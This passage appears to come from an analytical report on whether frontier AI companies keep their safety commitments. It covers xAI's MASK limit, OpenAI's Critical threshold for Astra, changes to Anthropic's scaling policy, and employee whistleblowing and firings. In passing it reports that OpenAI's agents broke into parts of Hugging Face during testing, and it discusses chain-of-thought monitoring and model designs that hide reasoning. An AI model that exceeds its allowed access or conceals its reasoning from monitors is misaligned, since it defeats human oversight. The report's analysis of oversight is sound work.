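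| Grok 4.20 | 27%, on a modified version | Yes |

The figures for Grok 4 Fast come from Microsoft's catalog page *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, and those for Grok 4.1 from The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy*. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports the improvement to 27%. xAI also corrected published MASK results in August 2026, when it revised its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) five days after the card's original date.

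Grok 4 stayed within the limit with some room to spare, so the promise required nothing new of xAI's main model. AI Lab Watch raised a more basic objection in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*: MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. If that is right, the 71.9% is poor evidence that the coding model was dangerous, though it is still good evidence of how xAI treats a limit that would stop a release.

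Google's best-known lapse was about timing. In 2023 it promised the White House that it would publish reports "for all new significant model public releases". It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on March 25, 2025, but didn't publish the model card, a shorter counterpart of a system card, until April 16. Google said that the March version was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. But the promise covered public releases, and people outside the company were already using the model. The promise had no deadline, and a forecaster who predicted a card on the day of release would have been wrong by 22 days.

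A similar dispute arose after Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard reasoning problems, on February 12, 2026. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had committed in its safety framework to new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". According to Gallagher, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied, and later added that further evaluations by Google had confirmed the launch was safe. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher inferred from the timing that the updated mode had been running on the new model all along, which is plausible but not established.

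OpenAI's case from the same month depended on the wording of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, which has two main levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI classed GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as its first with High capability in cybersecurity. Gallagher argued that this should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, and that OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it said it has no robust way to measure. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording unambiguous.

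In all four disputes, the company decided which category its own release belonged to. xAI called its model a coding tool, Google called one release experimental and another an existing model, and OpenAI placed Codex outside the group that needed extra safeguards. Each label was partly accurate. For a forecast, how easily a company can put its next release in a category the rule doesn't cover matters more than how strict the rule sounds.

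### What Anthropic kept and what it dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) has included both a promise that the company kept and one that it withdrew. The first version, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) by how dangerous they could be. Higher levels required stronger safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the safeguards weren't ready.

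Anthropic applied the ASL-3 requirements as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025. It said it could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need the stricter safeguards. These included classifiers (smaller models that monitor conversations and block dangerous ones) and more than 100 security controls, some of which made it harder to copy the model's weights out of the company's systems.

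Opus 4's safeguards cost Anthropic money and made the model somewhat less convenient to use. In tests, an earlier version of the classifiers had increased the computing needed to run a model by 23.7% and led to slightly more refusals of harmless requests. Eight days before the launch, Anthropic also amended its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. On a strict reading, it therefore kept a slightly weaker commitment than the one in force at the start of May. Even so, it released Opus 4 with safeguards it could have avoided by deciding that the model was below the threshold for requiring them.

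Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. It instead promised to delay development and deployment as needed to limit catastrophic risk, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" (quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*).

Forecasters using the 2023 text had to know whether Anthropic's models had exceeded what its safeguards could handle, and with version 3.0 they must also know how far ahead Anthropic believes it is and how large a lead it considers significant. Earlier versions already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without comparable ones, but version 3.0 made the position of competitors part of the main commitment. If several companies are level, none has a significant lead, so a company with this policy would have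 no duty to wait.

Holden Karnofsky helped design the original policy. By Gallagher's account, the reason he gave for the change was that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under that pressure. Chief scientist Jared Kaplan gave TIME a more familiar reason, that Anthropic could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

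Karnofsky's argument is easier to see if the chance of a pause is split up:

P(pause) = P(model reaches the threshold) × P(company finds that it has) × P(company pauses, given that finding)

Karnofsky's point is about whether a company recognizes that its model has reached a threshold, whereas people who worry about broken promises usually look at whether the company then acts. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities leave room for judgment, and an expensive consequence makes it tempting to judge that the threshold is still some way off. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model has reached the threshold. If the commitment requires an inexpensive safeguard, the company might recognize that the threshold has been reached 90% of the time and act in 95% of those cases, for an overall chance of about 86%. If it requires a ruinous pause, the company might recognize this only 50% of the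 time and act in 60% of those cases, for an overall chance of 30%. A forecaster who considered only the final decision would expect a pause 60% of the time, twice as often as it happened.

The critics think these reasons would justify dropping almost any commitment. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that all the laboratories "succumb to the incentives", and that Anthropic was only the most striking example because it had talked the most about safety. He blamed the companies for the race itself because, in his view, they had resisted turning their voluntary commitments into law. Gallagher noted that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not accept lower returns. She also criticized Anthropic for writing a separate,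 thinner document to comply with California's new safety law, so that its detailed commitments stayed voluntary.

Anthropic says its commitment to scaling safely has not changed. Kaplan's claim about competitors is hard to dismiss, since a pause by one company might only let a less careful one go first. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. By 2026 it had more to lose by keeping it, which is the power shift that Patell and Guest described for states.

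Anthropic had an occasion to apply the new text in August 2026, when it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" in a risk report, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, the company had no plans to release an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than its best public one, but was not slowing development in general. It described such unreleased models as a normal part of research. An analyst who posts as ChrisGPT told Axios that Anthropic was "essentially in the lead". Anthropic probably never had to consider the clause about a lead, because it also concluded that no pause was necessary as long as it followed its safeguards.

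The same report shows how a measurable trigger can stop being useful as models improve. Anthropic wrote that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in capability. If a threshold depends on those tests, deciding whether a model has crossed it becomes a matter of opinion at about the time the threshold becomes relevant.

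### OpenAI, Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI reached its highest threshold in the same month. In the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, a model was Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. OpenAI committed to halting further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, whereas a High rating only required safeguards before release.

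On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached that level. It slowed the release and paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On August 18 it announced a pause in some further model work. Altman wrote that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety and alignment, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. He also told a newsletter that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment".

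On September 1 OpenAI classified Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first of its models to receive that rating. On September 3, 27 days after the first warning, it began releasing the model to selected customers under the name GPT-6 Astra. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

This is fairly good evidence that the threshold changed what OpenAI did. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a delay to its flagship model was presumably unwelcome. Its 2025 framework also let it adjust its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, and it could have pointed to the fact that Anthropic was not pausing. However, OpenAI decided for itself which controls were strict enough and when it could resume. Outsiders also don't know when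 it would otherwise have released Astra, so the actual delay may have been longer or shorter than 27 days.

OpenAI was also changing its framework while applying it. On August 18 it told Axios that it was rewriting the document because most of it dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. That is a sensible reason, and a rewrite could make the framework stricter. But OpenAI was revising its criteria when it was under the most pressure to find that Astra met them. Anthropic had done something similar before Opus 4. A forecaster who expects a company to reach a threshold soon should also expect an amendment around then, and should save a copy of the old text.

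Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause as a possible model for later cases. In her view, the important thing is that companies give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, which no fixed delay can guarantee. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, called OpenAI's effort legitimate but also saw a practical motive, because he thought more of its researchers would leave without a pause. Several senior safety staff had already left. He expected the length of such pauses to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify alignment internally.

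### Which features go with a kept promise

This section describes six of these promises, chosen because they ended differently. The sample is too small and selective to estimate how often companies keep their word, and can only suggest which features deserve attention.

| Promise | Could outsiders measure it? | When was it due? | Cost of keeping it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20% of compute | No | By July 2027 | High | The team got far less, and OpenAI reads the promise more broadly |
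| xAI's MASK limit | Yes | Before deployment | Fairly low | xAI released a model over the limit |
| Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | No date | Low | Kept about three weeks after release |
| Anthropic's pause | Partly | When safeguards fell behind | Very high | Withdrawn |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards | Partly | Before release | Moderate | Kept, with a narrower security rule |
| OpenAI's Critical threshold | Partly | During development | High | Largely kept, by OpenAI's own judgment |

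A measurable trigger makes a broken promise visible, but it didn't make xAI comply. In both cases where a company kept a promise to its own disadvantage, the trigger was rather vague. The burden of proof seems to have helped. Anthropic and OpenAI each acted because they could not rule out that a model was dangerous, so uncertainty counted in favor of the safeguard. The reverse happened with GPT-5.3-Codex, when OpenAI lacked a robust test for long-range autonomy and the safeguards that depended on autonomy did not apply. Forecasters may learn more from asking who benefits from an unclear test result than from asking whether the threshold has a number.

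Deadlines appear to help companies keep commitments when they coincide with something the company wants to do. Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 safeguards to be in place before it launched Opus 4, so the staff who wanted the launch also had a reason to finish the safeguards. OpenAI's promise of computing power had a four-year window and no intermediate targets, so in any quarter a manager could give the chips to a product and still say the promise was intact.

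These cases barely test outside checks, because no outsider had the power to stop any of the releases. Journalists and watchdogs could compare xAI's score with its limit and note the missing Gemini card, but only after the releases. Google did publish its card within weeks of the criticism. That timing is consistent with public pressure having some effect on a promise that is easy to keep, but equally consistent with Google having planned to publish the card then.

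A clause about competitors weakens a promise on paper because it adds an exception that often applies. But OpenAI had such a clause and did not use it for Astra, while the Superalignment promise had none and fared badly. The clause mostly changes how a forecaster should judge the outcome. If Anthropic declines to pause because it believes it has no significant lead, it will still have complied with version 3.0 of its policy.

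How much a company must give up to keep a promise is the most promising of these features, but two cases fit it badly. xAI did not delay a secondary coding model, though it apparently had little to lose by doing so, while OpenAI held back its most important model. Perhaps xAI badly wanted a coding product, and perhaps OpenAI avoided resignations and another incident like July's, when its models broke into parts of the AI platform Hugging Face during testing. These explanations may be correct, but anyone who revises the estimated losses after seeing the result can make the theory fit every case. To test it fairly, a forecaster would have to write down what the company would lose by keeping a promise, and by breaking it, before the promise comes due.

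## How employee disclosures reach the public, and what is filtered out

Outsiders know how little computing power OpenAI gave its Superalignment team because people who knew the team's work talked about it. An employee disclosure is information about a company's conduct that reaches outsiders through a current or former employee, by any channel. Several people have usually decided what to pass on before a disclosure becomes public, and their omissions may have changed its meaning.

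Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The New York Times reported the exchange, and twenty House Democrats cited it in a letter to Altman on October 29 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its August reply to an earlier letter. OpenAI said in late October that its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the incident.

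All these accounts go back to one disclosure, and none makes clear whether the two employees foresaw a break-in or objected to weak monitoring in general. The public learned of the complaint only after the breach made it newsworthy. Complaints mostly stay inside the company when no accident follows, so the ones that become public seem to predict accidents better than complaints in general do.

### What outsiders can check

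| Channel | What outsiders can check | What usually drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Internal complaint | Nothing, unless someone passes it on | Complaints that managers resolved, and most that they ignored |
| Report to a regulator | Little at first, though the regulator may be able to demand documents | Dangerous conduct that breaks no law |
| Anonymous press interview | Concrete facts, such as whether a team still exists | The source's job and motives |
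| Leaked document | Wording, date and signatures, if it is authentic | Documents that the leaker lacked or held back |
| Resignation statement | Who is speaking and when they worked there | Confidential details, and the views of people who stayed |
| Open letter | How many people signed, and who the named ones are | Why everyone else didn't sign |
| Sworn testimony | Whether it fits the documents and other witnesses | Whatever neither side's lawyers asked about |

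A specific claim from an unnamed source can be easier to check than a general claim from a named one. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported, without naming a source, that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and given its leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of "chief futurist". Anyone could soon check whether Achiam had the new title. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, spoke on the record to Fortune (2024) about a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was fit to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune. Outsiders can't easily test his claim because they can't see the unpublished papers. If he is right, the research OpenAI does publish has also been filtered.

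A signed resignation statement at least gives the company specific claims to answer. After Leike wrote in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied within days and conceded that making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy" (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024).

Unlike most disclosures, an open letter can show how many employees share a concern. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development. Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, put the count at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8 to 10% of all staff at frontier laboratories. If so, the letter is much better evidence of widespread worry than any one resignation. The count doesn't show how many of the rest disagreed, were afraid to sign or never saw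 the letter.

### The record of Musk v. OpenAI

Courts can force disclosures that no journalist could obtain. Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued the company, Altman and Brockman in February 2024. He alleged that they "stole a charity" when they moved to a structure with a for-profit arm (Gold and Delouya, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*, 2026). On May 18, 2026, a nine-person advisory jury in Oakland unanimously found that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding the same day. The filing deadlines for his three claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022 (IBTimes Australia, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, 2026).

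The jury never decided whether Altman and Brockman had breached a duty to the nonprofit's mission, as Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* pointed out, so the verdict doesn't prove that OpenAI kept or broke its founding promise. Musk called the ruling "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. OpenAI's lawyer called the suit a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor.

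The lawyers submitted hundreds of pages of private emails, text messages and meeting notes, as well as Brockman's personal diaries. These records are useful whatever the verdict, because most people don't expect a jury to read such things. That makes them better evidence of what someone thought at the time than a later interview. Sutskever testified, as did Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member and an executive at Musk's companies. The case also revealed information about Musk, who brought it. Gold and Delouya mention texts in which Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, discussed possibly trying to buy OpenAI together, and testimony that Zilis had been a conduit for information about OpenAI to Musk after he left.

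The lawyers in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI were arguing about a charity and about what Musk knew and when, so a forecaster can learn more from the court record about OpenAI's founders, money and control than about how it tests models. Much of the material was also years old by the time outsiders could read it. Some of the testimony was opinion, which an oath does little to make more reliable. For example, two law professors testified that they saw no issue with the for-profit entity.

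### Contracts that keep people quiet

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to agree never to criticize the company. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, and those who signed could not reveal that the agreement existed. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a former employee was silent because they were content or because they had signed. Kokotajlo said he had given up his equity so that he could criticize OpenAI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Giving up the equity was evidence that he believed his criticism, but not that the criticism was accurate.

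Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and bore his signature. Within about a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from the promise not to criticize the company, unless that promise was mutual.

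After a company loosens contractual limits on criticism by former employees, outsiders should expect more criticism even if the company behaves exactly as before. Any difference in the number of critical statements about OpenAI before and after May 2024 therefore partly reflects the change in its contracts. Praise and silence from people who left earlier also deserve less weight than they seemed to at the time.

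Employees still had duties of confidentiality. In July 2024 insiders complained that OpenAI's agreements appeared to require staff to ask permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to bar such reports, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. Other companies have enforced contracts against critics. Meta used an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, from promoting her book about the company. When a former employee is vague, they may have nothing specific to say, or terms like these may prevent them from saying more.

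### What employees stand to lose

Most OpenAI employees work "at will", so the company can dismiss them without showing cause, and a dismissal could cost them large future payouts. Employees earn their stock awards gradually by staying, which is called vesting, and they usually forfeit any unvested stock if they leave or the company fires them.

Anthropic's stock market listing on November 19, 2026 gave the public some idea of how much its employees' equity is worth. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* put the combined equity of the company's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) explains the calculation. The prospectus lists about 1.77 billion shares under outstanding options and 1.03 billion under restricted stock units, which become shares when they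 vest. At the offer price of $83, these are worth $232.5 billion, or $43.9 million per employee. The figure doesn't subtract tax or the roughly $5.2 billion that employees would pay to exercise their options, and it excludes shares they already own.

The average is a poor guide to any one employee's stake. The prospectus gives no individual holdings, so the available breakdowns come from models. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimated that 598 non-founder employees would have at least $100 million each, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. Reuters could not verify the estimate. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* reports that as many as 2,800 have more than $10 million. If both figures are right, the median employee has around $10 million, or about a quarter of the average.

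The average also includes money that employees could still lose. None of the restricted stock units, worth about $85 billion at the offer price, had met their service condition when trading began. Of the $119 billion in paper gains on options at the end of September, $73 billion had vested. If the same proportion of options had vested by November, roughly three-fifths of the whole pool was still unvested. More than four-fifths of the staff joined after the end of 2024, when Anthropic had about 940 employees, and they probably have much less vested than the early employees.

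A recent hire who speaks out may therefore lose nearly everything the job promised. An engineer who joined in 2022 can afford to resign, and may already have sold shares in the $4.66 billion buyback from selected shareholders that IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) describes. But even early employees lose money if a disclosure alarms investors, because non-founder employees could sell only 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and up to another 35% after the annual results. Both groups have a financial reason to praise the company rather than criticize it, so their criticism is better evidence of what they believe than their praise.

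The listing could also give employees more to disclose. After those first two chances to sell, most employees will have to schedule sales at least 30 days ahead. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that the rule is partly meant to let executives discuss sensitive information with staff more openly. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that employees' stakes could affect how they approach safety decisions. Amodei said on the day of the listing that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems are safe and that the money "only strengthens our resolve".

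### What protects people who speak

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was mostly about illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to:

- drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
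- give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organization;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, while five of its seven former employees gave theirs. OpenAI responded that it already had an anonymous hotline. TheWrap's commentary *AI Employees Should Have a 'Right To Warn' About Looming Trouble* supported such a right and observed that OpenAI's safety staff had left because they were uneasy about how the company worked, not because of a secret, unsafe breakthrough. Forecasters may therefore be wrong to read a wave of departures as a sign of a hidden advance.

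OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024. In a late 2025 review, Transformer found that the policy offered few specific guarantees and noted that complaints go through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them. Anthropic was then about to publish its own policy, which would make it the second major AI company to do so. Meta and Alphabet did not answer Transformer's questions about theirs. Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblowing Initiative, wants companies to also publish how many complaints they receive and how they resolve them, which OpenAI had not agreed to do. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell whether a company's employees have no complaints or are afraid to make them.

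Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or has violated the law. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate, but not to journalists or outside safety groups. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. Transformer noted that SB 53 defines employees more narrowly than SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, and sets a higher bar for the information it protects.

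Senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, which would protect people who report AI security flaws or substantial dangers to the public. In October 2026, House Democrats wrote to Altman asking him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. That November, NPR still described federal AI regulation as a "vacuum".

### The dismissals of October 2026

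That request came after OpenAI dismissed Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, who all worked on safety or alignment. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper, co-authored by Wang and others, on the value of reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. By summer 2026 they were worried about designs that would let models do more reasoning without writing it down. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes what happened next.

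Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar one. Balesni said that OpenAI authorized him to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on the encrypted app Signal.

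On September 1, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", and OpenAI tried to find the leaker. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later, the company called all three researchers to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to October 1.

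The three fired researchers each described a different explanation from OpenAI. Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak said he was told only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and was given no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang said OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access, and that in September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone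 outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information.

OpenAI denies retaliating. Its research leaders wrote on October 9 that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the three had published, and that the company does not fire people for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the statement. The company told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It told The Wall Street Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the firings, and that Wang's access to the inbox was not itself the problem. OpenAI did not publish details of what the three had done.

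In their letter, the three urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety assessors, to preserve its ability to monitor its models and to protect open discussion with outside researchers. They also denied being the source of the leak, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, replied that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it. He thought a better early test would be whether OpenAI wrote clear rules on how staff may work with outside groups, which the letter had also requested.

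The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Employers often keep the details of a dismissal private whether their reasons are good or bad. Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak if, as Korbak says, they are a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, but they also erased a record that might have cleared the researchers. Koch, writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), emphasized that OpenAI fired the three researchers two days after Brockman signed a White House accord in which companies agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But the hunt for the leaker began before the accord, so the timing has another possible explanation.

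All three were outspoken about safety, which also looks suspicious, but an honest leak investigation could lead to the same people. It would first question employees who work with outside researchers, and those employees are likely to care about safety. Better evidence would be what happened to the others whom security questioned, and whether OpenAI has kept employees who broke the same rules but never criticized it. In an earlier case, in 2024, OpenAI fired two safety researchers over alleged leaks, as The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reported. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Two similar disputes make retaliation somewhat more plausible, but they would also be unsurprising at a company that is strict about secrets.

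Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). But he later mentioned a third possibility, writing that part of him wished the firings were just "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

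Whichever account is right, the dismissals may have frightened the people who stayed. Korbak said colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. To illustrate the effect on a forecast with invented numbers, suppose a company has a 30% chance of hiding a serious problem. If it has one, someone on its staff goes public 60% of the time. If it doesn't, someone raises a false alarm 6% of the time. Fear then cuts both rates by two-thirds, to 20% and 2%. A disclosure still has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises the probability of a serious problem to 81%. Silence used to lower that probability to 15%, but now lowers it only to 26%. If fear mostly deters people with weak cases, the remaining disclosures are stronger evidence than before, but silence is still less reassuring than it was.

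Wang expects the same fear to affect private conversations with outside evaluators. She wrote that employees may be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

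## How accurate employee warnings have been

Contracts and fear affect how much outsiders hear from employees. How far to believe what they do hear depends largely on the kind of claim, and insiders make four kinds of claim about frontier developers:

- an observed fact about how the company works, such as the size of a team or whether anyone monitors a test;
- a forecast of what the company will do;
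- a forecast of what the technology will do;
- a judgment of the leaders' motives.

A single resignation statement can contain all four kinds of claim. Coxon announced his exit from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, in seven posts that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed in Turkish translation. He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the risks well (an observed fact) and that superhuman systems able to hack anything will arrive soon (a forecast about technology). He also wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing straight to self-improving superintelligence (a forecast about the companies), and that Anthropic stayed in the race because it believed nobody else would act responsibly (a judgment of motives). Coxon had trained models at the two companies for three years, but that experience doesn't make him equally reliable on all four claims.

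### What insiders know that outsiders don't

Employees have the biggest advantage over outsiders on questions of fact. An engineer knows whether her team got the chips it asked for, which an outsider usually can't find out. But each employee sees only part of the company, and a former employee's knowledge goes out of date. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in October 2026, wrote that as far as he knew he had never encountered a colleague with experience making airplanes or nuclear reactors safe. His statement, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, could be true even if OpenAI employed such a person on a team that Robinson never met.

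The advantage is smaller when employees forecast what their company will do. They know its current plans and how managers handled the last conflict between safety and a deadline. But a few executives make the big decisions, partly in response to competitors, investors and governments, which most employees understand no better than a good journalist does. Plans also change. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reported that on August 28 OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. By the end of September OpenAI had paused the training of its latest models, so even an accurate leak of the training schedule early that month would have led to a wrong forecast.

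How much insiders' knowledge helps them forecast technology depends on how far ahead they are looking. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have internal models far more powerful than anything they have released. Someone who has used those models knows roughly what the public will see in the next several months. Nobody has used the models of 2030, so an insider's forecast about them is mostly just another expert opinion. Hubinger's estimate of more than a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade isn't far from what researchers said in a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. Nolan notes that the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, and at 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. The comparison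 is rough because the questions differ, but it doesn't suggest that Hubinger's estimate depends on anything he has seen at Anthropic.

Judgments of motive are the hardest to use. An employee may have watched an executive in dozens of meetings, more than most outsiders have, but still has to infer the motive from the behavior. The employee often does so after losing an argument with that executive, and no later event will show who was right. The useful part for a forecaster is usually the behavior the employee reports, such as "they ignored two requests for more monitoring", rather than a conclusion like "they only care about money".

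### Twelve claims and what became of them

In the table below, a claim counts as borne out only if the company, a document or a named colleague with direct knowledge has confirmed it. "Open" means the predicted date hasn't come or there is no agreed test.

| Speaker and claim | Kind | What happened | Company's reply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous sources, November 2023: an OpenAI discovery called Q* could threaten humanity and contributed to Altman's firing | Technology, motives | The work led to a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024 | Declined to comment | Misleading |
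| Kokotajlo, June 2024: Microsoft tested an early GPT-4 in India without a joint safety board's approval | Fact | Microsoft confirmed the test | Microsoft at first denied it | Borne out |
| Kokotajlo, 2024: 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 | Technology | OpenAI claimed to have reached AGI in September 2026 | No direct reply | Open, and depends on the definition |
| OpenAI staff, July 2024: the company squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into a week | Fact | The model came out on schedule in May | A representative conceded that the schedule was compressed | Largely borne out |
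| Kokotajlo, August 2024: OpenAI's AGI safety staff fell from about 30 to about 16 | Fact | OpenAI had disbanded its Superalignment team in May | None to Fortune | Plausible, unconfirmed |
| Zoë Hitzig, February 2026: OpenAI may come to break its own rules on advertising | Company | She set no date | Ads will not affect ChatGPT's answers | Open |
| Two OpenAI employees, 2026: the company does not properly monitor new models during tests | Fact | Its agents broke into Hugging Face in July | Conceded that it could have responded earlier | Borne out |
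| Coxon, September 2026: people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone | Fact | Two named colleagues confirmed it | Amodei mostly agreed with Coxon | Borne out for those who spoke |
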